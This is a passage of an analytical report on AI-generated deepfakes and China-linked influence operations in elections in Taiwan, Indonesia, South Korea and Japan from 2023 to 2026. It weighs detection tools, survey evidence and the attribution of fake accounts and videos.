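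In Indonesia, forgers kept real footage and replaced the sound. Lilik Mardjianto, a journalism lecturer, told The Conversation that several clips used AI voices to make politicians seem to speak other languages. President Widodo appeared to speak Mandarin, and two of the candidates to succeed him, including Prabowo, appeared to speak Arabic. Prabowo's clip was unusual among political fakes because it flattered him. Indonesia has more Muslims than any other country, and Nuurianti Jalli, who studies disinformation in South-East Asia, said people there see fluent Arabic as a good sign in a leader.

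The speech went viral during the official campaign, which ran from 28 November 2023 to 10 February 2024. Interviewers were showing it to voters from 2 February, so it was circulating at least 12 days before the vote. *Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024) reports that 18.6 per cent of the roughly 2,000 people surveyed said they had seen the clip before. After everyone had watched it, 28.2 per cent thought Prabowo had really given the speech. Fact-checkers could refute it with the original footage, but Jalli said those she spoke to feared they were only catching up, debunking clips "after millions of people watched it".

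A candidate usually denounces a fake confession within hours, but he has less reason to correct a fake that makes him look more pious or down-to-earth than he is, and can leave that to others. In May 2026, an AI-generated image spread in South Korea of a man seen from behind, wearing a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket and carrying shopping bags through a traditional market. He looked like Cho Kuk, who was running in a parliamentary by-election three weeks later. Cho's campaign denied making the image, but people had already viewed it thousands of times, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

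### Voices with nothing to compare

The earliest known deepfake aimed at Taiwan's presidential race was an audio recording. In August 2023, five months before the vote, several news organisations received it in an email promising "an inside story" about a visit that Lai, then vice-president, had made to the United States. In the 58-second recording, a voice like Ko Wen-je's criticised the trip and claimed that Lai's team had paid people 800 dollars each to attend a welcoming party. The recording could damage both candidates, Lai through the accusation and Ko by making him seem to be spreading gossip.

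The TPP soon denied that Ko had said any of this and took the file to Taiwan's Investigation Bureau, which concluded that the voice was most likely synthetic. The forger had sent the file to journalists instead of posting it, which gave editors a chance to check it before the public heard it.

In Indonesia's most prominent audio fake, Surya Paloh, chairman of the National Democratic Party, seemed to scold Anies Baswedan, the presidential candidate his party was backing. Muhtadi and Wihardja suggest the aim was to make Anies look like Paloh's puppet. The recording circulated as the soundtrack of a video during the same campaign weeks as Prabowo's Arabic speech. In the survey, 23.2 per cent said they had come across it before, and 17.6 per cent of all respondents thought the conversation had really happened. More people had come across the recording than the Arabic speech, but fewer believed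 it.

Audio of this kind is hard to disprove, partly because there is little to check it against. A fact-checker can search the web for a frame of video and find the older footage it came from, as the Center did with Xi, but a voice clone speaks new sentences, so there is no earlier recording to find. A leaked conversation also has no audience, published schedule or second camera. Only Paloh and Anies could say for certain that they had never had the argument, but it embarrassed their side, and they would have denied a real quarrel just as firmly.

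The sound of a recording can hold clues that it is fake, such as missing breaths, pitch that varies too regularly, or high-frequency energy that a human throat would not produce. But messaging apps compress audio files by discarding fine detail, including much of what an examiner would look for. Playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it on a phone also adds the echo of a real room. Genuine speech that has been compressed or re-recorded in these ways can sound artificial, so an odd sound doesn't prove that a recording is fake.

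Comparing the voice with known recordings helps less than it once did, because cloning software learns to reproduce the same qualities that traditional speaker identification compares. A poor match is still evidence against a recording's authenticity, but a good one may now mean only that the forger used decent cloning software.

### What detection software reports

A deepfake detector is a neural network that engineers train on large collections of labelled real and synthetic media until it learns patterns that separate the two. It splits a new file into short segments and scores each one, usually between 0 and 1. Someone must then choose a threshold above which the file counts as suspicious. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings.

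South Korea's National Forensic Service finished a detector of this type in April 2025, two months before the presidential election. Financial News' *AI to Block Deepfakes... Completion of Detection Model Development* (2025) reports that the developers used 690,000 videos and 1.62 million audio files. The program estimates the probability that a suspect file is synthetic and the degree of alteration at each moment, which helps an examiner find a doctored sentence in an otherwise genuine speech. In May and June 2025 the service analysed 60 items from 15 cases, 13 of which involved presidential candidates. The interior ministry said the software also works on recordings degraded by repeated uploading, but the announcement included no error rates, so the claim is hard to assess.

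Even a known error rate doesn't tell an official how likely a flagged recording is to be fake, because that also depends on what share of the files are fake. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine recordings. If half the files that police submit are fake, a flag is right 95 per cent of the time. But if an election office scans 2,000 posts and 100 are fake, the detector flags 95 of the fakes and 95 of the 1,900 genuine posts, so a flag is right only half the time. Accuracy also tends to fall when a forger uses a new tool whose output wasn't in the detector's training data.

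Detectors of synthetic speech can also miss fakes made from real speech. Every word in the Yoon confession was Yoon's own, in his own voice, so even a perfect detector would have found nothing synthetic. Harmless processing, such as noise removal, can produce a high score, and so can a parody. Taiwan's police found signs of AI in a July 2026 video in which a cancer-causing chemical spoke in President Lai's voice, but that finding could not show whether the video was lawful satire.

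A detection score also doesn't identify who made a recording. The ministry hoped to combine its detector with an earlier program for analysing phone scams so it could show that a forger had imitated a specific politician's voice, but that would identify only the person imitated. Identifying the forger requires evidence from outside the recording, such as account records, payments, seized devices or a witness.

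The clips from South Korea's 2025 presidential race show that a detector may resolve only a small part of a deepfake case. In one video, Yoon seemed to pull a wig off Han Dong-hoon, a contender for the People Power Party's nomination. It had nearly 1.4 million views by mid-April. Another video showed Lee Jae-myung in a detention cell. The Kathmandu Post's *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea's presidential election* (2025) adds that anyone could make a realistic campaign-style deepfake in under two minutes with public tools. On 16 April, seven weeks before the vote, Lee's team filed a complaint with the Seoul police against YouTubers it accused of spreading deepfakes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung's Side Files Complaint Against YouTuber for 'Deepfake Distribution'*. The NEC meanwhile adopted a detector called Aegis, according to *Korea's election watchdog introduces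 AI solution to detect deepfake videos*.

On 29 May, five days before the vote, the NEC filed its first complaint under the deepfake clause, against three YouTube channel operators. Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* lists the material as images of candidates in prison uniforms, which had appeared 35 times on online community boards, and ten videos that imitated news reports with AI-generated female newsreaders. The targets included Lee and Kim Moon-soo, the People Power Party's nominee.

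Lee and Kim were both campaigning in public, so anyone could tell without software that they were not in prison. But Lee was on trial in several cases at the time, and a picture of him in a cell could work as an insult or a prediction even for viewers who knew it was fake. The news-style videos were potentially more deceptive because an invented newsreader can deliver a plausible claim. A fact-checker then has to investigate the claim itself, because proving that the newsreader is synthetic doesn't show whether the claim is true. The NEC could act against the people running these channels because they were identifiable, whereas the person who emailed the Ko recording had taken care to stay anonymous.

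### Cases that stayed open

A video from 2023 appeared to show Cheng Wen-tsan, then Taiwan's vice-premier, entering a hotel room with a woman. It was a public scandal by December, about a month before the presidential vote, in which Cheng was not a candidate. *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (Lin, 2026) reports that the police said they could not conclusively show the video to be inauthentic, which does not mean that they found it genuine.

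An examiner can prove that a video is fake by finding its source footage, clear traces of synthesis or evidence that the person was elsewhere. If the examiner finds none of these, the video could be real, the forgery could be good, or the available copy could be too poor to show the flaws. The video could also be real footage of a lookalike, which no test for synthesis would reveal. Proving that a recording is genuine takes different evidence, such as the original file and the camera, hotel records, footage from another angle or a witness. The people who have that evidence may not want to provide it, because whoever films a politician secretly has reasons to stay hidden and nobody in the video is obliged to help.

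Cheng's case therefore can't count as a confirmed deepfake, or as an example of the liar's dividend.

In the South Korean province of South Gyeongsang (Gyeongnam), the dispute was over who had ordered AI videos and how realistic they were. On 28 May 2026, six days before the local elections, a member of Governor Park Wan-su's own campaign alleged that Park's staff were producing deepfakes to defame rivals, with help from provincial civil servants, according to Herald Business' *Police raid South Gyeongnam governor-elect's camp over deepfake, election interference allegations* (2026). Park belonged to the People Power Party, and his main opponent was Kim Kyung-soo of the Democratic Party.

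The whistleblower had been in charge of making videos, but his account was hard to interpret. He told the provincial election commission that the campaign had distributed 32 deepfakes since about mid-March. Asia Business Daily's *Police Raid Gyeongnam Provincial Office Over 'Deepfake and Election Interference' Allegations* reports that he admitted to making only one deepfake himself, a music video, along with 19 ordinary short clips. He also said nobody had told him to make deepfakes defaming Kim. He said he had made some on his own initiative and deleted them as soon as he realised they were illegal.

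The commission asked prosecutors to investigate nine people on 29 May. Park won re-election on 3 June, and police searched provincial offices six days later. In August, investigators sought to arrest four people, including current and former officials, whom they accused of ordering deepfakes that attacked Kim and of supplying internal material. *'박완수 캠프 딥페이크 의혹' 4명 영장 기각* (주, 2026) reports that a court refused because the investigators already had much of the evidence and the suspects needed to be able to defend themselves. In September, the regional broadcaster KNN reported that police had cleared the whistleblower and a journalist of spreading falsehoods, partly because of evidence that officials had given instructions for the videos.

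On 27 November, six months after the allegation, police decided that the disputed videos were not hard to distinguish from reality, according to 이 (2026), in *'선거법 위반' 박완수 지사 불송치...캠프 12명 송치*. They found no direct evidence against Park but sent 12 other people to prosecutors on suspicion of other offences. A prison sentence or a fine of at least one million won would have cost Park the governorship, as an editorial in Busan Ilbo noted. On 2 December prosecutors charged ten of the 12, none of them for making a deepfake. Nine face charges over payments for promotional videos and three over civil servants' part in the campaign, with some people in both groups, according to 정 (2026), in *박완수 도지사 캠프 관계자 등 10명 재판 넘겨져*.

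The police found that the videos were not realistic enough to be an offence under South Korean law, but they did not rule out the use of AI. Voters could not have known this when they went to the polls in June, because investigators took another half a year to assess the accusation. The allegation of deepfakes was the late shock in this race, and it reached far more of the national press than any of the videos had.

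### The decisive late fake

Of the best-known fakes, only a synthetic endorsement by the businessman Terry Gou had the last-minute timing that forecasters predicted. It appeared on polling day in Taiwan in January 2024. The Ko audio came out five months before that vote, and the Lai video about eight weeks before it. The Yoon confession had been online since the previous autumn.

A fake released in the last days of a campaign leaves opponents little time to reply, but it also has little time to spread. Indonesia's two clips had longer to circulate, and each reached roughly a fifth of voters, if survey respondents remembered correctly. To account for Prabowo's first-round win, the Arabic speech would have had to win him the votes of about 46 per cent of the people who had seen it, and the Paloh audio about 37 per cent of those who had heard it. Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial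 Intelligence* rightly calls the clips' effect on votes uncertain, since either could have swayed some people, but it is very unlikely that either one made Prabowo president.

All these fakes were detected, which limits what they can prove. A fake that worked might never have come to light, so a list of detected fakes will contain too many crude ones. An NEC official told Korea JoongAng Daily in May 2026 that the commission increasingly depended on software because many AI videos now look real to the naked eye, and that it struggled to identify material shared in closed group chats. Newer tools mostly avoid the mismatched lips and the line on the forehead that helped checkers in 2023.

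Still, a fake has to reach a great many people to change the result of a national race decided by several points, and a fake that spreads that widely is hard to keep secret. The politician knows the recording is false and has good reason to complain, at least when it is unflattering. Rivals, reporters and the politician's relatives are likely to receive a clip that has reached millions of phones. The objection is stronger in a contest as close as Yunlin's in 2026, where a cloned voice message in a few village chat groups could switch the 87 votes needed without a journalist ever hearing it.

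A successful fake could also be widely known but accepted as real. It would then be recorded as an ordinary scandal in which nobody believed the politician's denials. Disputed recordings like the Cheng video are therefore a better place to look for an undetected fake than fact-checkers' archives. A perfect fake can't be ruled out, but that isn't evidence that one existed.

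## Foreign-linked operations from 2023 to early 2026

Whoever faked the Ko Wen-je audio could email it once and disappear. A covert network is harder to hide because its accounts have creation dates, old posts and patterns of activity. Researchers relied heavily on those traces to work out who was behind the synthetic material aimed at Taiwan's January 2024 election and Japan's February 2026 election.

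They most often pointed to a network known as Spamouflage, which Google calls Dragonbridge and Microsoft calls Storm-1376. According to BusinessWorld, it has been active since at least 2017. In August 2023 Meta attributed it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The network had been running for about five years when ChatGPT came out, so AI can explain only what changed afterwards.

### From e-book to synthetic presenter

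On 2 January 2024, eleven days before Taiwan voted, accounts linked to Spamouflage began promoting an e-book, "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen", on TikTok, X, Facebook and other platforms. The 318-page book falsely accused Tsai, the outgoing president, of corruption and promiscuity. *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024), by the Australian think tank ASPI, traced the document to Zenodo, a repository for research data. Operators linked to the network had earlier posted a document there claiming that Covid-19 came from the United States. The operators also sent links to the Tsai book to well-known Chinese-language commentators.

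The book at first puzzled Tim Niven of Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group. GIJN's *Lessons from Taiwan’s Resistance to an Election Disinformation Wave* (2024) quotes him as saying, "Nobody's reading a spammy book that someone spammed into their email." Researchers soon concluded that it was a script for videos. AI-generated presenters read short passages aloud and cited the book as if it were an authority.

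Channels linked to Spamouflage posted at least 490 videos about the book on YouTube between 4 and 10 January, when YouTube suspended all of them. ASPI recognised one presenter as a stock avatar from D-ID, an American company that offered it only to paying subscribers. ASPI did not suggest that D-ID knew who its customer was. Another video seemed to come from an app made by Mobvoi, a Chinese AI company.

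*Seeing is not believing (part II)* (Li, 2024) reports that the Taiwan FactCheck Center tried similar online tools and could make a good-quality film in under half an hour. At that rate, 490 different videos would have taken at most 245 hours, or a working week for about six people. Filming human presenters would have required a studio and people willing to show their faces. Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024) reports that the network had used AI newsreaders since at least February 2023 and was using them more often by the time of the election. One AI presenter from its Taiwanese campaign also appeared in videos blaming the United States and India for unrest in Myanmar. This is good evidence for the forecast that AI would let foreign operations produce more, at least in video.

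Distribution still depended on accounts prepared in advance. Several fake accounts were the first to share the Tsai clips, and others left identical comments underneath. The FactCheck Center looked more closely at the accounts behind a similar video, in which a synthetic host claimed that Lai Ching-te had mistresses. It found 101 accounts that had posted, shared or commented on the video. Of these, 98 had first posted between September and December 2022, more than a year before the election, and had posted almost nothing else since. Their profile pictures came from other users or celebrities.

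Taiwan's Investigation Bureau traced the AI videos from their first uploads on to Facebook pages, some of them run by people in Cambodia and Myanmar. From there the videos reached Taiwanese groups that normally discussed entertainment, religion or neighbourhood affairs. Reaching these groups mattered more than the fake comments because the groups had real members.

Accounts differ on how far the Tsai material spread. Hung, Fu and colleagues write in *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election* that it quickly flooded the main platforms, reached Wikipedia and spread faster than attempts to correct it. Google found that the campaign had "practically no engagement from organic users", meaning real people outside the network. Both can be true if the operators posted a lot and hardly anyone responded. Google can see activity on YouTube that outside researchers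 cannot, so its finding is strong evidence for that platform, but it doesn't cover the Facebook groups.

### Two late fakes

On 9 January 2024, four days before the vote, accounts on X, Facebook and TikTok simultaneously posted an altered copy of Lai's latest campaign film, *On the Road*. A synthetic voice and redrawn lips made him seem to admit to having an illegitimate child and to worry about a sex scandal. Austin Wang, a political scientist at RAND and the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, examined the case in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the 2024 Taiwan Presidential Election* (2025), published by the Friedrich Naumann Foundation. Hundreds of personal accounts and groups shared the video on Facebook, and similar ones appeared on the messaging app Line. Some of the Facebook accounts had AI-generated or face-swapped profile pictures that made them look like local residents. Because a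 generated face belongs to no real person, investigators can't trace it to an owner, as they often can with a stolen photograph.

Public interest in the rumour jumped after 9 January. Wang found no significant effect on Taiwanese opinion as a whole, but Lai's ratings fell among supporters of his opponents. Wang also judged that AI material played only a minor part in the wider disinformation campaign.

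Even this drop is hard to attribute to the altered film. Two days earlier, an anonymous user of a hacking forum had posted a fake DNA test that supposedly proved the child existed. ASPI counted nearly 20,000 mentions of the rumour by inauthentic accounts, over 13,000 of them on 12 January. Mainstream media covered the story on 9 and 10 January, and a KMT legislative candidate referred to it in public. Voters who thought less of Lai that week could have been reacting to any of these, and the DNA test could have been faked without AI. The people whose ratings of Lai fell already supported someone else, so they could dislike him more without changing their vote.

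The second late fake appeared on election day, when Storm-1376 posted YouTube clips in which a voice that sounded like Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, endorsed one of the presidential candidates. Gou had left the race in November and never formally endorsed anyone. Microsoft judged the voice "likely AI-generated" and reported that YouTube acted quickly, before the clips reached a significant number of users. Microsoft did not give a view count or say how long YouTube took.

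A forged letter from Gou endorsing the same candidate had circulated a few days before the clips. Fact-checkers had already debunked the letter, and Gou's campaign had announced legal action, so anyone who had followed the story had reason to doubt the audio. The operators used voice cloning to repeat a false claim they could also have made without AI, and it gained them little, at least on YouTube.

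Microsoft called this election the first in which it had seen a state actor use AI-made content to try to influence a foreign vote. It distinguished between making such content and spreading it. Storm-1376 created material for at least two of the campaigns Microsoft recorded before the vote, and in several other cases it amplified AI-made items. Counting every fake that Chinese accounts shared would therefore overstate how many they made. Taipei Times (2024) quotes Microsoft's judgement that the impact of such content in swaying audiences "remains low", and its warning that China's experiments might prove effective later.

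Hung and colleagues argue that false information did not change political decisions in the short term, but that over the years it does influence how Taiwanese people discuss national identity, China and the United States. That is plausible, and it would explain why operators persist with campaigns that seem to fail. However, Hung and colleagues relied on news reports, government documents and fact-checks, which record what circulated but cannot show a slow change in opinion or its cause. At a later seminar, Hung attributed Taiwan's resilience to early warnings and cooperation between the media, fact-checkers, government and platforms.

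ASPI also thought the operations probably had minimal impact. Lai's victory suggests that they failed to swing the presidency, but his party lost its legislative majority on the same day. ASPI thought discontent with living costs and domestic policy was a more likely cause of that loss than the operations.

### A leftover prompt and a network run by hand

By February 2026, a team led by Wang had found an instruction to an AI model in an article on a Chinese content farm, a website that publishes cheaply made articles in bulk. According to *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026), the instruction asked for a version of the article for Taiwanese readers, in Traditional Chinese characters, historically accurate and no longer than 500 words. Someone deleted the line within two minutes of publication, but it stayed in the page's editing history.

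The instruction is unusually direct evidence of the intended audience. Investigators normally have to infer the audience from an article's language, and people in Hong Kong and many overseas Chinese communities also read Traditional characters. As Jao argues, the reference to a Taiwanese audience rules out the possibility that the article was meant for everyone who reads the script. The line is also good evidence that whoever produced the article used a language model to adapt it, a job that once took a writer who knew both places.

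The line doesn't identify that person, though. A commercial content farm could also want Taiwanese readers, since it can make money from advertising. The line also doesn't show that the article was false, since the person asked for historical accuracy, or how many other articles the same process produced. Foreign-linked accounts were active again before Taiwan's local elections in autumn 2026, but the instruction, as Jao describes it, doesn't concern a vote.

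A network that Meta removed in the last quarter of 2025 had a much clearer political purpose. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) lists 154 Facebook accounts, 23 pages and one Instagram account that originated in China and targeted Taiwan. They promoted Beijing's positions and criticised the DPP. Pages with names such as Taiwan Gossip Net claimed that Taiwanese volunteers ran them and invited readers to send anonymous complaints about public affairs. The operators wrote in traditional Chinese characters, routed their connections through Taiwan and had an Android app. They spent about $15,000 on advertising, mostly in Hong Kong dollars, Chinese yuan and Taiwan dollars.

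Jao concludes that the network appears to have relied on manual coordination. Meta did not draw this conclusion, but it described no use of AI by this network, while in the same report it described in detail the synthetic journalists in a Pakistani operation and the AI-made branding in a Russian one. Meta would probably have mentioned similar material from the Taiwan network if it had found any. It could still have missed text written by a language model, which leaves no visible trace once pasted into a post.

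About 93,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's pages. Some of these followers may have been fake, and others may not have read the pages. Even so, the figure compares well with the response to the Tsai videos, and the operators seem to have built this following through patience, local-looking pages and paid advertising. An earlier China-linked network that targeted Taiwan, Japan and Myanmar used AI more modestly. The Record reported that some of its fake profiles probably had AI-generated photographs.

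OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) supports the view that an established audience matters more than the software. In a Russian operation, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The main difference seemed to be the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

### The campaigns against Takaichi

Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister in October 2025, angered Beijing that November by suggesting that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could justify Japanese military action. After news broke in mid-January 2026 that she would call an early election, hashtags calling her a traitor and demanding her resignation began to spread on X. Nikkei, a Japanese business newspaper, identified about 400 Chinese-linked accounts behind such posts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Over 400 China-Linked Accounts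 Conducted Online Operations Criticizing Takaichi During Japan's Election*.

Nikkei examined the accounts that had posted the hashtags. They gave almost no personal information and posted similar content in coordination. Many posts concerned Takaichi and the Unification Church, whose ties to her party had been a scandal since the assassination of former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022. At least 76 per cent of the accounts were created in December or later. By 4 February, four days before the vote, X had restricted or frozen more than 40 per cent of them.

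Anonymity and repeated hashtags are weak signs on their own, because many Japanese X users are anonymous and Takaichi had many domestic critics. The cluster of new accounts is more suspicious, although it could be ordinary people joining a heated argument.

Nikkei mentioned AI videos among the network's methods. OECD's *AI-Driven Disinformation Campaign Targets Japanese Election*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes AI-generated images from the same accounts and classifies the case as harm that has already occurred. However, software wrote that summary, and the classification goes further than Nikkei's assessment. Based on how far the posts spread, Nikkei judged that their impact on the election was limited.

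Another investigation, by the internet analysis company Japan Nexus Intelligence, found far more accounts. It counted about 3,000 created between 19 and 24 January, according to The Asia Business Daily's *3,000 Critical Accounts Active Ahead of Japan's General Election*. About 1,000 posted attacks on Takaichi and her policies in Japanese and English, and 2,000 shared them. The account names followed a common pattern, and the company also found simplified Chinese characters in hashtags, pictures from Chinese state media, images that looked AI-generated and Japanese that read like a translation.

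The clumsy Japanese is odd for an operation with access to AI. By early 2026 a good language model could write fluent Japanese, so the operators either used a poor model, used a good one carelessly, or didn't use one at all. This is evidence against the forecast that AI would improve the language of foreign propaganda, at least for the accounts that investigators caught. Bad Japanese helped investigators identify those accounts, and a network that wrote well would have been harder to detect.

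The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, found a smaller cluster of 35 X accounts and nine Tumblr channels that portrayed Takaichi as a reckless leader backed by a cult. One post had more than 1,000 views but only two likes. The three investigations used different methods and may have counted some of the same accounts, so their totals cannot be added.

Unlike these investigators, OpenAI could see the planning. In mid-October 2025, shortly before Takaichi took office, a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit her. She had just criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. The user's draft covered immigration, the cost of living, American tariffs and her supposed links to the far right. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress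 report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

OpenAI's investigators then searched for a hashtag from the progress report that translates as "right-wing symbiont". They found it on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, beside memes that matched the plan. One Pixiv account had posted five cartoons and marked four of them as AI-generated, though apparently not with OpenAI's models. By late November, no video on the YouTube channel that OpenAI examined had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. Posts on X typically drew no response.

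These figures leave out deleted posts, and the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. But the user's reports on wider activity also describe weak results. One unit made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150, or 0.3 per cent, received more than 300 shares or comments. The same reports describe at least hundreds of staff across China. They also describe experiments with Chinese models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, run on the operators' own computers, so the operators had other tools when ChatGPT refused to help.

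This campaign began about three months before anyone knew there would be a February election, so it is evidence of hostility towards Takaichi rather than a plan to influence that vote. OpenAI published its account of the campaign more than two weeks after the election.

### Evidence about who was responsible

A clue is stronger evidence against a suspect the more likely it is if the suspect ran the accounts than if someone else did. If it is ten times as likely, it multiplies the odds against the suspect by ten. ASPI noted that Spamouflage accounts attacking Lai tended to post between 9am and 9pm Beijing time. This helps rule out an operator in Europe, but a Taiwanese prankster would probably keep similar hours because Taiwan is in the same time zone as Beijing.

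Language and file data are somewhat better evidence. The Tsai book's metadata showed that its maker had used WPS, a Chinese word processor rarely used outside the mainland, and AI memes of Lai contained simplified characters, which Taiwan does not use. However, a forger could plant either clue. Both may also reflect where one person learned to write, so counting them as independent proofs would exaggerate the case.

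The content of a post is the weakest evidence of a link to Beijing, since people can agree with Beijing without working for it. Sometimes it isn't clear whom a fake was meant to help. In late December 2023, a TikTok video showed an old interview with Rob Wittman, an American congressman, dubbed so that he seemed to endorse Lai. It could have come from a supporter of Lai, or from someone who wanted Lai to look like Washington's candidate.

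An account's history is usually more informative. Some accounts that attacked Lai had earlier targeted a Chinese virologist, an exiled businessman and various dissidents in Spamouflage campaigns. Few Taiwanese voters would target all of these people. The overlap is strong evidence that the same network was involved, but it is weaker evidence of who controlled the accounts in January 2024, because accounts can change owners.

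Private records that match public posts are even stronger evidence. The "right-wing symbiont" hashtag was rare and slightly unnatural in Japanese, so strangers probably did not invent it independently just as the user was reporting its launch. One X account that used it in November had spent several days in January insulting a Chinese dissident and a human rights group, both of which China's police had targeted earlier.

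Technology companies have the best evidence because they can see logins, payments and prompts, but they rarely publish enough for outsiders to check. Meta said that its Taiwan network originated in China but did not name an operator. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not prove or disprove everything its user had claimed, and officials who write progress reports have a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes another group of accounts, probably Chinese, that requested material in Japanese and, for Taiwanese audiences, in Traditional Chinese. Their prompts used the vocabulary of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

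China rejects these accusations. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, called the FDD's analysis "groundless" and told Reuters that the Chinese government opposes and combats fake accounts and disinformation. A government would probably issue this denial whether or not it was responsible, so it is weak evidence either way. The accusers also have interests, since the FDD exists to strengthen American national security and OpenAI competes with Chinese AI companies. But several organisations with separate access to data have traced Spamouflage to China, and the evidence for its Chinese origin is strong. For Nikkei's 400 accounts, the published evidence supports coordination and a probable link to China, but not the conclusion that an official ordered the campaign.

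## Foreign-linked accounts and videos in Taiwan's November 2026 elections

The memes and videos that OpenAI traced to the campaign against Takaichi drew almost no viewers. Videos with a suspected link to China drew far more before Taiwan's local elections of 28 November 2026. Foreign news agencies such as Bloomberg and Reuters treated the vote as a midterm exam for President Lai Ching-te, according to *九合一明投票！外媒點名雙北、高雄 BBC揭中國網軍500支AI假影片* (沈, 2026).

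In June 2026, five months before the vote, a cybersecurity expert warned of a coordinated disinformation campaign on Facebook. Focus Taiwan's *Fake Facebook posts linked to China election influence* (2026) reports that the expert suspected a Chinese test run to build networks that could later be used to target the November elections. The suspicion was hard to check at the time, because a network built for later use can look much like one that posts for some other reason.

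### The noxparable videos

In the last week of the campaign, BBC Verify (the BBC's fact-checking team) and The Reporter (an independent Taiwanese news outlet) published a joint investigation of a network that had released more than 500 fake videos aimed at the DPP. Most carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts with that name. *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026) reports that the videos had drawn tens of millions of views across several platforms since May 2025, more than half of them in the four months before the vote.

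Four months is less than a quarter of that period, so the audience grew sharply as the election approached. The operators may have stepped up their work for the election, but public interest in politicians rises before any vote, and an account that has been posting for a year usually has more followers than a new one. The May 2025 start date suggests that the operators were interested in more than the local elections, since it was two months before the first recall votes and a year and a half before the mayoral elections.

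In 2024, Spamouflage posted about 70 videos a day about the Tsai e-book on YouTube. If the investigators found most of the noxparable videos, that network released roughly one a day. Google saw almost no real users responding to the e-book videos, but if "tens of millions" of views means at least 20 million, the noxparable videos averaged at least about 40,000 views each.

The comparison is rough because the figures come from different platforms, and some of the views may be repeats, automated or from outside Taiwan. Even so, this is better evidence than anything from 2024 that AI-made material with a suspected foreign source can reach a large audience. The larger audience didn't come from making more videos.

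The style of the noxparable videos probably helped them spread. They showed Lai in a McDonald's uniform or a child's clothes and Tsai performing pop dances, rather than synthetic presenters reading from a book. People share clips like these because they are funny, and a viewer can enjoy one without believing anything new about Lai.

Other videos in the set made factual claims. One was that Lai held an American green card and would abandon Taiwan if war broke out, which the presidential office called completely untrue. Another revived the rumour that Tsai had faked her doctorate from the London School of Economics, although the university had confirmed the degree in 2019. The total of 500 therefore includes both ridicule and lies, and the view count for the whole set can't show how often voters saw the green card story.

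Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, was another main target. Shen is a legislator and long-standing critic of Beijing, and Taiwanese politicians regard the Taipei mayoralty as a stepping stone to the presidency. The most widely shared deepfake of him put his face on a man taking drugs. Shen denied taking drugs and took legal action. By 8 November, 20 days before the vote, Taiwanese fact-checkers had confirmed that a video of him apparently taking drugs was a deepfake, according to Radio Free Asia's Mandarin service.

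The network treated some KMT candidates more favourably, flattering Ko Chih-en, the party's candidate in Kaohsiung. One invented scene showed her fighting Shen in a classroom, though the two were running for office in different cities. The pattern is good evidence of which side the makers favoured, but it doesn't implicate the KMT, which could benefit from such videos without asking for them. The party had said in February that it opposed outside interference, according to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan steps up AI defenses as China election interference fears grow* (2026).

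In late October, Shen was also the target of a fake recording in which a clone of his voice seemed to talk about taking kickbacks from purchases of American weapons. Shen told reporters he had lost count of the smears, according to the Taiwanese site Newtalk. He said many of the clips came from abroad but many Taiwanese passed them on, and he warned that forwarding one could also be a crime. In an earlier case over sexual fakes, people who had forwarded the material apologised, and Shen forgave them. On 5 November his campaign said that a fake clip of his voice had been removed 73 minutes after it was reported to Meta through a government system, according to SETN's *AI深偽沈伯洋聲音！數發部與Meta「73分鐘」通報＋下架假訊息* (2026). The 73 minutes do not include the time the clip was online before it was reported.

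Foreign activity is harder to count when ordinary users forward the content. A clip made abroad may get most of its views from genuine domestic accounts. Removing the original uploader's account does not remove copies already in family chat groups.

### How strong is the link to China?

BBC Verify and The Reporter found that some of the accounts spreading the videos had ties to Borderless, a Chinese company. Taiwan's National Security Bureau had previously accused the company of "cognitive warfare", the Taiwanese government's term for influencing a population through manipulated information. Many accounts that claimed to be in Taiwan mixed simplified characters into their posts, and most of their profile locations were in mainland China or Hong Kong. The accounts posted mainly during office hours.

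The link to a Chinese company is the most specific of these clues, because there are few innocent explanations for one in a supposed Taiwanese voter's account. But the link concerns some of the accounts that distributed the videos and doesn't establish who made them, since anyone can repost a watermarked clip. The bureau's earlier accusation carries less weight because the bureau answers to the president whom the videos mocked.

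Like Spamouflage's posting times in 2024, posting during office hours doesn't show whether the posts came from China or Taiwan. It is better evidence of paid work, because a hobbyist would be more likely to post in the evening or at weekends. The posting hours, simplified characters and profile locations together make it likely that people in China ran at least part of the distribution. They don't show whether a government office was paying those people.

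An earlier case suggests that Borderless may be a Chinese content farm. On 28 April 2026, a student on a motorcycle hit a police officer in Tainan from behind, and a bus then ran over and killed him. A video that looked like surveillance footage later went viral. It showed the student repeatedly checking her motorcycle for damage while ignoring the injured man, and many people abused her online. The Taiwan FactCheck Center established that someone had altered the footage with AI. Newtalk reported in July that Doublethink Lab had then found a suspected link between the video and a Chinese content farm whose name translates as "Borderless Group". This is probably the company in the BBC investigation, though the shared name alone doesn't prove it.

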